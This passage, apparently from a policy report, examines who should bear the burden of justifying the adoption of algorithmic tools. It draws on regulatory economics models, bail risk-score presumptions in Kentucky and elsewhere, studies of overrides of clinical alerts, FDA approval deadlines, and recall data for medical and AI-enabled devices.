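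This result supports advocates of permissionless innovation only in part, because none of the three arrangements is a refuser's burden. Even under the single request, the product stays out until the evaluator expects it to do more good than harm. If the evaluator already expects that at the start, the firm applies at once and does no research. The model therefore supports a lighter adopter's burden where testing is expensive, as in trials that need patients or troops. Running a program on stored scans usually costs far less, which favours a stricter standard for that part of the testing.

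### What vendors choose to submit

Vendors usually know more about their products than regulators do. Henry and Ottaviani leave this out, but Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, build their model around it. A firm privately knows whether its product looks more or less promising. It can run up to two public experiments, and after each result it can continue, withdraw or apply. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm and can only accept or reject applications. It would accept the more promising product after one success but require two from the less promising one, and it cannot tell which is which.

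The regulator can deter the worst products, but some that fall just short of its standard still get through. Raising the cost of applying doesn't solve this, because the regulator then takes an application as a sign of the applicant's confidence and accepts more of them. As a result, it rejects fewer good products but approves more bad ones. An institution that adds paperwork without adding tests might get the same result.

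The effect of testing costs on wrongful approvals depends on how long the firm has been testing. When tests are cheap, a firm with a weak product will often test again before applying, so the regulator trusts early applications more and wrongly approves more of them. After a long series of tests, wrongful approvals are more likely for firms that find testing expensive, because the regulator takes their persistence as a sign of quality.

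Carpenter and Ting compared these predictions with records of drugs that the FDA had approved. They treated later serious label changes (for 196 drugs) and withdrawal from the market in another rich country (for 1,071 drugs) as signs of a wrongful approval. They used a firm's size as a stand-in for low testing costs. Among larger firms, apparent errors on both measures fell as firm size rose for drugs with long development times, as the model predicts. For short development times, the model predicts the opposite pattern, which was statistically significant in only one subsample, of 18 drugs. The records therefore partly support a complicated theory. The drug-review deadlines that Congress and the FDA agreed on in 1992 provide another test of it.

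### Whether to wait or to learn by using

These models end at approval, but institutions also learn after they adopt a technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up output growth but may prove harmful. In their model, some sectors cannot return to the old technology if the harm appears. The longer it doesn't appear, the more confident people gradually become that it never will.

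Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up later, because waiting has an *option value*, meaning that someone who hasn't yet made an irreversible choice can still use whatever they learn next. In their illustration, the chance that the technology is harmful starts at 20%, any harm takes 20 years on average to appear, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without harm, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. Better technology calls for slower adoption because they assume that damage grows with capability. In its January memorandum, the Pentagon draws the opposite conclusion from rapid progress, but its main argument concerns rivals, which Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves out.

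Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the harm at the same speed no matter how many sectors adopt the technology. They defend this as a simplification and concede that people might learn something from early adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harm is discovered only through real use, and that the chance of discovering it rises with the share of the economy that has adopted.

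A numerical version of Gans's two-period model shows how much this matters. It assumes that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and that there is a 20% chance the technology is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Where people learn by study, they have an 80% chance in the example of discovering the harm during the first period, whatever the level of adoption.

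| How people discover the harm | Best first-period adoption if they can reverse it | Best first-period adoption if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | 100% | About 69% |
| Through study | 100% | 0% |

Waiting is best only when adoption is irreversible and study can reveal the harm. In that case, waiting is worth 0.61 and adopting at once is worth 0.38, so the option value of waiting is 0.23. If study had less than a 37% chance of finding the harm, adopting at once would be better. When adoption is reversible and adopters learn through use, Gans's reasoning can even justify a gamble that looks bad in the short run. If the technology lasted for only one period, adoption would be worthwhile up to a 25% chance of harm. With a second period, the limit rises to about 39%, because adopters learn in the first period whether to continue.

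The dispute between these economists is therefore largely about facts that differ from tool to tool. A hospital can measure how often a program misses a tumour by testing it on stored scans, but it must put the program into use to learn whether radiologists stop looking carefully once they have it. A court can stop using a transcription tool in an afternoon, but it cannot undo the months a defendant spent in jail because of a bad risk score. Thierer's case for trial and error is strongest for a tool whose faults appear only in use and whose effects the institution can undo.

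### Why a small first stage can teach most of the lesson

When harm appears only in use and adoption is hard to reverse, the best plan in Gans's model is often partial adoption followed by expansion if no harm appears. This is the theoretical case for staged rollout. However, the first stage of 69% is much larger than a pilot because Gans assumes that the chance of discovering the harm is proportional to the share adopted, so a 1% rollout has a 1% chance of revealing it.

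For many software faults, the chance of detection depends more on the number of cases tested than on their share of total use. If a tool fails in 1 of every 1,000 uses on average, a first stage of 3,000 cases has a 95% chance of exposing the fault, even though it covers only 0.3% of a million uses. If the institution completes that stage and expands only after a clean result, the tool causes about 53 failures on average. That is 3 in the first stage, plus a 5% chance of the remaining 997. The average rises to about 741 with a 300-case first stage and 1,000 with no stages.

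These figures depend on the early cases resembling the later ones, and a rollout that begins in three city hospitals may show little about a rural clinic. The stage must also last long enough for the harm to appear, which could take months if the tool predicts reoffending. Someone must be able to stop the expansion, and the old way of working must still exist.

The burden of justification applies again at the end of each stage. If a pilot ends and nobody has collected usable results, the tool stays where it is when adopters bear the burden, but spreads when refusers do. In both economic models of learning, people treat the absence of bad news as good news, which is reasonable only if somebody would have noticed and reported any harm.

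An institution can also stage adoption by type of use. Acemoglu and Lensman show that when firms bear less than the full damage they cause, a well-chosen policy that allows adoption in low-damage sectors and delays it in the others until a set date is better than no regulation. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it has little in common with the supervised experiments usually given that name. The policy suits an army that wants software for travel forms now but has doubts about software for targeting. In their model, however, confidence grows simply because time passes without harm. In practice, a clean record on travel forms is very little evidence of how software would perform in targeting, which would need its own trials.

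### Weak tests, captured testers and excluded objectors

The quality of the test may be the models' most fragile assumption. Suppose the approver in the worked example believes a flawed tool passes each trial with probability 0.7, but the true figure is 0.95 because the vendor has chosen easy cases. Requiring five clean trials would then catch only 23% of flawed tools, and an approved tool would have a 16% chance of being flawed instead of 4%, even though the rule's text is the same. Getting that chance below 5% would take 31 clean trials.

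Vendors have reasons to choose such tests. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, model a government agency whose overseer can veto its proposals but sees only part of its work. The agency puts too much effort into the part the overseer can see and too little into the rest. A vendor in the same position might produce a thick validation report and neglect the unusual cases. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment in which people playing researchers could manipulate the choice of sample to win approval. They manipulated it largely as theory predicts, and they always benefited from having that option. The people judging their results departed significantly from the theory, so relying on approvers to correct fully for a biased sample would be risky.

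In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the evaluator who decides on approval also bears the loss from a bad one. A court that approves its own software bears only part of that loss, so it would accept weaker evidence than litigants would, even if every test result were reported honestly. A tester who depends on the vendor for future work could also accept weaker evidence.

Objectors barely appear in these models, since the firm usually does the research and the only other player is an official. When the burden is on the refuser, an objector's ability to examine the tool may matter more than the threshold, as it did for the driver Bhusal. If a rule gave objectors a working copy of the tool, realistic cases and the money for five trials, they would catch 83% of flawed tools, the same share as under the adopter's burden. The two defaults would then differ mainly in who tests the tool and who pays for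 the testing.

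## Experiments and field studies on people who must explain rejecting a machine

The formal models treat an objector as someone who decides whether a test is worth running. Where a rule governs individual decisions, the objector is usually a judge or doctor who has a few minutes to accept or reject a recommendation. Requiring them to justify overrides could prevent careless ones, or it could make them follow advice they believe is wrong. Much of the evidence comes from American bail hearings, where judges have overridden many risk scores.

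### The presumption in Kentucky's bail law

In Kentucky, a judge decides on what terms a defendant may leave jail before trial. The judge often sets money bail, which the defendant must post to get out. Kentucky has scored defendants with an algorithm since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, but for decades judges could decide without it. In 2011 the legislature, worried about the cost of a growing jail and prison population, required judges to consider the score and created a presumption that defendants at low or moderate risk would go free without money bail.

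The tool was a checklist, not a machine learning model. A court officer added up points for things like a pending case or an earlier failure to appear in court. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then phoned a judge, described the case and gave the risk level but not the points. The judge usually decided within minutes.

Judges could override the presumption of release more easily than its wording suggests. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to the criminal justice system* requires a judge to give written reasons for denying a defendant the credit of $100 towards bail for each day in jail, or for exceeding the caps on bail for minor offences. The subsections that create the presumption do not require written reasons for departing from it. The presumption also depends on whether the defendant poses a low or moderate risk, which leaves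 room for a judge to disagree with the score. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports that a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone.

The Kentucky General Assembly (2011) required a written order from any judge who refused release on drug charges that may lead to presumptive probation. A 2015 Kentucky bill would have raised the standard in those cases to clear and convincing evidence and required reasons specific to the defendant. But the main release statute, as FindLaw reproduces it for January 2025, still requires written reasons only for denying the jail credit. For most defendants, then, Kentucky had a strong presumption that judges could override with very little effort.

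### How far Kentucky's judges followed it

The share of defendants released before trial rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). It would have risen by 37 points if every judge had followed the presumption. Within a couple of years, the share had fallen below its starting level. The median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overriding the presumption about two-thirds of the time. Some judges released more than 70% of these defendants this way, and others almost none.

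The Intercept (2020) cites Stevenson's finding that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. The overall release rate rose by only 4 points, so most of the people spared money bail would probably have paid it and been released anyway. They were better off, but the legislature had wanted fewer people in jail. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial gain had disappeared.

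Stevenson's full study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), uses records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to look for a sudden change when the law took effect in June 2011. A sharp break at that date is good evidence that the law had an effect, but it doesn't show which part was responsible. The act ran to about 150 pages and also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which changed the mix of defendants who reached a judge. The later decline is harder to interpret, because Kentucky switched to a different scoring tool in mid-2013 and other things may have changed by then.

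Stevenson and Doleac suspect that elections explain much of the resistance. Kentucky elects its judges, and voters may punish a judge who releases someone who goes on to commit a crime, while hardly noticing when a judge jails a harmless person. If so, judges have a much stronger incentive to detain than to follow a presumption for release.

### A recommendation as cover from blame

Albright asks why the presumption changed any decisions at all. Kentucky's judges could already learn each defendant's risk level, so a recommendation based on that level gave them no new information about the defendant. It might still have made a mistake less costly to the judge. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

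*c*<sub>d</sub> / *c*<sub>m</sub> < *p*<sub>m</sub> / *p*<sub>d</sub>

*c*<sub>d</sub> is the burden on the judge of detaining someone, and *c*<sub>m</sub> is the burden of being blamed for releasing someone who then misses court or is arrested again. *p*<sub>m</sub> is the chance of that misconduct, and *p*<sub>d</sub> is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail. Suppose *c*<sub>m</sub> is ten times *c*<sub>d</sub>, and half of the defendants given money bail stay in jail. The judge will then set money bail whenever the chance of misconduct exceeds 5%. If a recommendation to release halves *c*<sub>m</sub> by letting the judge share the blame with the legislature, the threshold rises to 10%.

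Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, leaving out offences for which the new law directed police to issue citations. High-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, served as the comparison group. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

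Albright also compared defendants just below the high-risk threshold with those just above it, before and after the law. This isolates the effect of the recommendation better, because defendants who scored 13 received one and those who scored 14 did not. The effect was about 6 percentage points on a base of 16%. The law had also made it compulsory to discuss risk levels, which judges had previously used in an estimated 80% of cases. Allowing for that, Albright concludes that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The rate of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, although their low risk was already obvious.

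The results fit the theory that judges wanted protection from blame, but they don't prove it. The recommendation came from a statute, and some judges may have followed it only because they thought the law required it. A study of immigration detention that Albright cites found the reverse effect. After US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed its release recommendations, its release rate halved, though the agency changed its risk predictions at the same time.

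Easy overrides also leave room for bias. In a presentation of the Kentucky research, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Requiring judges to give fuller reasons might have discouraged some of those overrides, or at least given a reviewer reasons to compare.

### Virginia, New Jersey and Dane County

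In 2002 Virginia adopted a scoring worksheet statewide to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders least likely to reoffend, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail to a lighter punishment such as probation. The worksheet was advisory, with no presumption for or against following it. Stevenson and Doleac found that the diversion rate among eligible offenders went from 34% to 33%. Some judges diverted about 20% of low-risk offenders, while others diverted almost 70%.

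Garrett and Monahan (2018), in *Judging Risk*, surveyed Virginia's judges and found that a sizable minority were uncomfortable using risk assessment in sentencing. One reported paying little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Most judges said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. If a judge agrees that an offender is low-risk but has no treatment programme to send him to, the judge will appear in the data as having rejected the recommendation.

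New Jersey's results look very different. Its reform took effect in 2017, and the number of people in jail awaiting trial was about 44% lower at the end of 2018 than three years earlier. New Jersey requires judges to explain in writing why they depart from the recommended release conditions, which is a heavier burden than Kentucky's few words by phone. But the state also nearly abolished money bail and made prosecutors apply for detention and justify it at a hearing. Stevenson and Doleac point out that its judges also had less reason to fear voters, because they are appointed by governors, two of whom had championed the reform. The written explanations may have contributed to the fall, but nobody can tell how much.

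Risk scores have had mixed effects elsewhere. Judges in Cook County, which includes Chicago, went against the tool 85% of the time in a review of more than 1,500 cases cited by Garrett and Monahan. In Lucas County, Ohio, detention rose after the court adopted a risk assessment, according to an opinion article in The Hill.

The best evidence on how a risk score affects a judge who can freely ignore it comes from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the judge received a risk report only in even-numbered cases. Across 1,891 cases, the report had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did after release. The trial tested the effect of giving the judge the report, not of requiring an explanation for rejecting it. Comparing it with Kentucky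 suggests that a legal presumption increases a score's effect, but the two places differ in too many other ways to say by how much.

Requiring people to justify overrides makes more sense if the advice they override is usually good, but the evidence on this conflicts. Economists who studied bail judges in one large American city estimated that about 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. But *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the Dane County trial, found that the algorithm alone would have produced worse results than the judge did. A court would need to compare its own tool with its own judges to know whether discouraging overrides would help.

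### Liability for ignoring a correct warning

People may feel pressure to follow a machine even where no rule requires them to explain rejecting it. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail killed someone. The calls came partly because the bail was out of line with the risk assessment. Doctors have a similar fear of a malpractice suit in which the patient's lawyer shows the jury that the software had found the tumour.

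Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested that fear in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked US adults to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or cancer (682), and randomly varied what participants learned about AI. The figures show the share of participants who found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

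| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When a doctor rejected a correct AI warning, the share of people siding with the patient was 17 points higher in the brain bleed case and 14 points higher in the cancer case than when the doctor used no AI. Telling people that half of the AI's alarms were false made them much more forgiving in the brain bleed case, but the change in the cancer case was smaller and not statistically significant. Published error rates, like those on the model cards that federal regulators have just stopped requiring, might protect a doctor who had good reason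 to distrust an alert.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or unusual care and a physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every scenario. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, they showed no similar leniency towards a physician who rejected the advice and provided standard care.

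Neither experiment supports the worry that doctors will ignore good AI advice because following it exposes them to lawsuits. A doctor who expected jurors to react as the participants did would have a reason to follow the machine, at least when it recommended ordinary care or raised an alarm. For a radiologist, that could mean ordering more scans and biopsies for patients who turn out to be healthy. However, the participants read short written cases alone, while real jurors hear experts, argue with one another and follow a judge's instructions. Many malpractice claims also settle without a jury. The experiments measured only the reactions of potential jurors, so they don't show whether radiologists change what they do.

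### When an override takes effort

The clearest randomized evidence on making it harder to depart from advice comes from prescribing software, which mostly uses fixed rules instead of AI. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) studied 248 clinicians in 47 practices. In some practices, the software asked clinicians to type a justification when they ordered an antibiotic for an illness that didn't need one, such as a common cold. The software added the justification to the patient's record, or noted there that the clinician had given none if the box was left empty.

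Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in practices with the justification box, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group. The box therefore accounted for a reduction of about 7 percentage points. In the year after the researchers removed it, prescribing in those practices rose to about 10%, close to the control group's rate. Clinicians seem to have responded to having to explain themselves each time rather than learned a lasting habit. Kentucky's judges also returned to their earlier habits, although the law there stayed in force.

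The antibiotic trial tested a duty to explain under favorable conditions, because the researchers chose illnesses for which the advice was almost always right. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a much heavier burden in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. Their alert made it very difficult to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect. Clinicians dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13.5% without the hard stop. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

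A rule that reduces overrides can thus improve some decisions and damage others. Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A clinician correctly overrides 40 of the wrong ones but also overrides 100 good ones. If requiring an explanation deters 80 of the mistaken overrides and 10 of the correct ones, the clinician makes 70 more correct decisions. But if each missed error does more than eight times as much harm as a mistaken override, patients are worse off. An institution that measures only how often staff follow the tool would record a success either way.

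Explaining an override should therefore take enough effort to make someone think, but not so much that they can't do it in an emergency. A one-sentence text box may achieve this, but a call to a supervisor at three in the morning probably won't. The right amount of effort also depends on the tool's accuracy, so a hospital should reconsider a demanding explanation requirement when the vendor replaces the model.

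### Whether override records reveal faults

Requiring reasons also produces a record that could help an institution find out that its tool is failing. In *Cranky Comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) examined 120 medication and care alert rules, each with at least ten comments from clinicians overriding it. From the comments, they judged that 62 of the rules were broken and another 13 could be improved. The broken rules were about a quarter of all active rules in the system, far more than the researchers had expected.

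When the researchers ranked rules by how often clinicians commented on them, they did no better than chance at finding the broken ones. When they searched the comments for signs of annoyance, 16 of the 20 rules at the top of the list were broken. A clinician who writes that the patient had the recommended test last week tells the hospital what to check, while picking "not clinically appropriate" from a menu meets the requirement without giving any useful information. Kentucky's "flight risk" is just as uninformative.

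Free-text explanations take time to write, however, and courts have too many cases to write a full opinion in each. In a challenge to bail practices in Harris County, Texas, where judges had departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, a federal appeals court declined to require written opinions, which it estimated would number 50,000 a year. A sentence or two in each case would be more realistic, and a computer could search these explanations for recurring complaints, as the researchers who studied alerts did.

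Some faults would still go unrecorded. If an AI tool misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees, there is no override to explain. Bail decisions are also hard to check, because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. If judges reject a thousand recommendations to release, the tool may be underestimating danger or the judges may be too cautious, and the judges' reasons alone wouldn't show which.

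The effect of requiring reasons also depends on who reads them. Staff have some incentive to be candid with an engineer who can correct the tool, but if the reasons go to a superior who counts overrides when deciding on promotions, they can avoid trouble by accepting the recommendation and writing nothing. China's reported duty to explain rejections could have that second effect, and the tool would then appear to improve as people stopped objecting to it.

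An institution can reduce this risk by asking people for reasons when they override the recommendation and in a random sample of cases where they accept it. People could then no longer count on agreement to avoid explaining a decision, and reviewers could look for errors that both the person and the machine had missed. The institution could also have a second reader decide some of the same cases without seeing the recommendation. This would cost more than a text box, but it would help show whether overrides had become rare because the tool was good or because people had stopped challenging it.

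## Safety records of drugs, devices and chemicals under different burdens

A hospital that makes overrides harder can see within a year or two how its staff respond. It takes much longer to learn whether a burden of justification keeps dangerous products off the market, because the harm may appear only after millions of people have used them. Drugs, medical devices and industrial chemicals have decades of safety records, and the rules for them changed at known dates or differed between countries. But legislators didn't make those changes at random, and a simple count of recalls can mislead.

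### What the 1962 amendments made drug companies prove

Under the US drug law of 1938, a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new medicine was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling the medicine. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the sedative thalidomide for the FDA, kept it off the US market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete. She was still doing so when doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects.

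Congress responded with the 1962 amendments, which required companies to wait for FDA approval before selling a drug. Previously, they could sell it if the FDA didn't object. Companies could also no longer rely on praise from doctors who had tried the drug, and had to supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. Such studies normally compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't.

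The amount of evidence required has since fallen for some drugs, but the burden of proof is still on the company. In a statement to Congress, the lawyer Sasinowski (2014) described three accepted forms of evidence. The usual standard is two adequate and well-controlled studies. Since 1997 the statute has also allowed one such study with "confirmatory evidence". The FDA may also accept a single study if its results are statistically very persuasive and a second would be hard to run for practical or ethical reasons.

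The 1962 amendments also applied to medicines that had come onto the market since 1938. The FDA and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed more than 3,000 of these products, and the FDA eventually judged about three in ten ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of these rejected drugs for years, and everyday use had not exposed the failures. Some of the drugs may have worked, since a company could give up an old product rather than pay for a trial. Still, the review is evidence against relying on trial and error in the market instead of testing, because a patient who recovers after taking a useless pill cannot tell that the pill did nothing.

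### Approvals just before a deadline

In 1992 drug companies agreed to pay fees to the FDA in exchange for faster decisions. The FDA committed to reviewing most priority drugs within 6 months and most others within 12. After 1997 the 12-month limit became 10 months. Companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective, but reviewers had less time to examine the evidence.

Daniel Carpenter, who had modelled the FDA's errors with Michael Ting, studied the effect with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. Their March 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Harvard Gazette (2008) quotes Carpenter as saying that the drugs approved just before a deadline were two to three times as likely to leave the market over safety concerns. They were also two to seven times as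 likely to receive a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter conceded that his team had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records were also missing some. The correction covered 88 drugs approved shortly before deadlines and 226 others. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* also reports a version with follow-up through 2007.

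The FDA published its own list for its rebuttal. On that list, 5.7% of deadline drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 2.7% of the others, and 11.4% received new black box warnings, compared with 8.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The last row of the table combines the two outcomes from that list and counts each drug once.

| Share of drugs with a safety withdrawal or new black box warning | Approved just before a deadline | Approved at other times |
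|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected study | 15% | 5% |
| Corrected study, followed through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% |
| FDA's list, followed through 2007 | 15% | 10% |

With follow-up through 2007, the two sides nearly agree about the ordinary drugs. They differ over the 88 deadline drugs, but the gap between 15% and 20% is only four or five drugs. The FDA was right that the difference in its own data could be due to chance, but its list contains only 11 withdrawals, so even a real doubling of the risk could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

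Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first showed that the deadlines affected the timing of FDA decisions. Among priority drugs still under review, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did, which is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline.

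The evidence on safety is weaker. Across 337 drugs, deadline approvals had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The second estimate is imprecise because withdrawals are so rare, and its standard error implies a 95% range of about 1.5 to 32. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the problems arise in the final weeks of review, when reviewers settle the label and might consult outside experts. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee, and FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they were rushing to finish labels.

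*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputes these results. It reports errors in the data and missing variables, and finds that the link between deadlines and safety problems is neither robust nor statistically significant after correcting for both. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so much of the criticism of the original study came from the agency's staff. Most of its defence came from the researchers who conducted it.

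Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Those drugs had more reported adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the pattern was strongest for the drugs reviewed fastest. No fee agreement explains a rush before a holiday, so these results make it more plausible that hurried decisions are worse, but they don't show how large the effect of the 1992 deadlines was.

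The bunching of problems before deadlines does not prove that the drug supply as a whole became more dangerous. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2006) found no statistically significant difference in the rate of black box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 act. The act's fees also paid for more reviewers, which may have offset some of the harm from haste. An institution that sets a deadline without hiring more testers lacks this offset, as the Pentagon did when it ordered the newest AI models into use within 30 days.

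### Drug lag

The deadlines were meant to help patients, and the main complaint against the 1962 amendments had been the harm caused by waiting for new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman observed in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year had fallen by more than half since the amendments. Critics answered that the decline had begun earlier and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless. Other researchers found that British patients often got new medicines years sooner than American patients did.

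The 1992 act greatly reduced the delay. The median time to approve a new medicine fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the act, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians. In the 1980s companies launched only 2–3% of new drugs in the United States first, but by 1998 they launched 60% there first. The act doesn't explain all of that change, since companies also choose where to launch for commercial reasons, but a year's less waiting probably influenced them.

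In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues tried to measure both errors in years of life. They estimated that faster access under the act had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years, while the drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most 56,000. Such estimates depend heavily on how much each drug helps an average patient, and the loss figure leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings. Even so, the gap is wide enough that faster review could have been worthwhile despite letting in some bad drugs. Carpenter and colleagues themselves accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

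The FDA can also shorten the wait by moving some of the testing to after approval. Under its accelerated approval programme, which began in 1992, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign such as a shrinking tumour, but must then confirm that patients benefit. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* puts the median time to confirmation at 3.2 years and reports that most of the drugs passed. A patient with a fatal cancer often could not wait that long for the drug. The programme's weakness is enforcement, because a company already selling a drug has less reason to hurry than one waiting for approval. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* questions how far the FDA can make companies finish the required studies on time.

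### Devices cleared by similarity and devices fully approved

Medical devices seem to offer a cleaner comparison, because their two main routes to market have operated side by side for decades. One is 510(k) clearance, which is based on similarity to an existing device. The other, premarket approval, is stricter and is the only one that usually requires a clinical trial.

*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, found that 80 of the 113 most serious US device recalls from 2005 to 2009 (71%) involved devices cleared through 510(k), the lighter route. Early findings like this seemed to count against 510(k), but the recall share needs to be compared with the share of all devices that took that route. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, followed every device that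 came to market from 2008 to 2017 and found that 99% had used 510(k).

The result reversed when Dubin and colleagues counted devices instead of recalls and allowed for time on the market. Makers recalled 27.1% of the 310 fully approved devices, compared with 10.7% of the 28,246 that the FDA had cleared as similar to existing devices. For the most serious class of recall, the figures were 5.2% and 0.8%.

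A higher recall rate among devices that had clinical trials would not show that trials make devices more dangerous either, because riskier devices are more likely to need trials. The FDA requires full approval for devices such as implanted pacemakers because a fault in one could kill, while a powered wheelchair normally goes through 510(k). Suppose that a trial before sale halves the chance of a recall. A trial would then lower a pacemaker's chance from 40% to 20%, while a wheelchair that never had a trial might have a 10% chance. The pacemaker would still be twice as likely to be recalled as the wheelchair.

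Comparing devices within one medical specialty removes some of this bias but often leaves too few devices for a reliable comparison. In Dubin and colleagues' data, makers of cardiovascular devices recalled 33% of those fully approved and 13% of those cleared by similarity. In orthopaedics, fully approved devices had the lower recall rate, 4% against 11%, but that 4% is one recall among 24 devices.

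Two further problems affect any count of recalls. The FDA monitors fully approved devices more closely after sale, so it is more likely to find their faults. It also lets makers modify these devices through supplements, and records any resulting recall against the original approval. It did this for the Sprint Fidelis, a heart defibrillator wire whose fault was introduced through a supplement. A single approval can accumulate dozens of supplements, often with little new clinical evidence.

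The routes also differ less in depth of testing than the legal standards suggest. An earlier study that Dubin and colleagues cite found that only 27% of the studies behind full approvals of cardiovascular devices were randomised, and 14% were blinded. The recall records show that the maker of a fully approved device is more likely to have run a clinical study, but that a weak study can still satisfy the FDA, so they can't show whether the stricter route saves lives.

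### Recalls of AI devices

Almost all AI devices took the 510(k) route, so researchers can compare them by how much clinical evidence each maker reported and avoid the worst of the bias from mixing the two routes. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 AI devices on the FDA's list. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) in 182 recall events, 109 of which concerned wrong diagnoses or measurements.

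About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearance misses failures that appear soon after release. This fits the formal models, in which a fault common enough to appear within a few months of use is also common enough for a moderately large test to catch.

After adjustment for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (likely range 1.6 to 4.7). Devices made by publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those made by other companies. Lee and colleagues wonder whether investors push public companies to launch too soon. Another possible explanation is that public companies sell more units, so more users can notice a fault.

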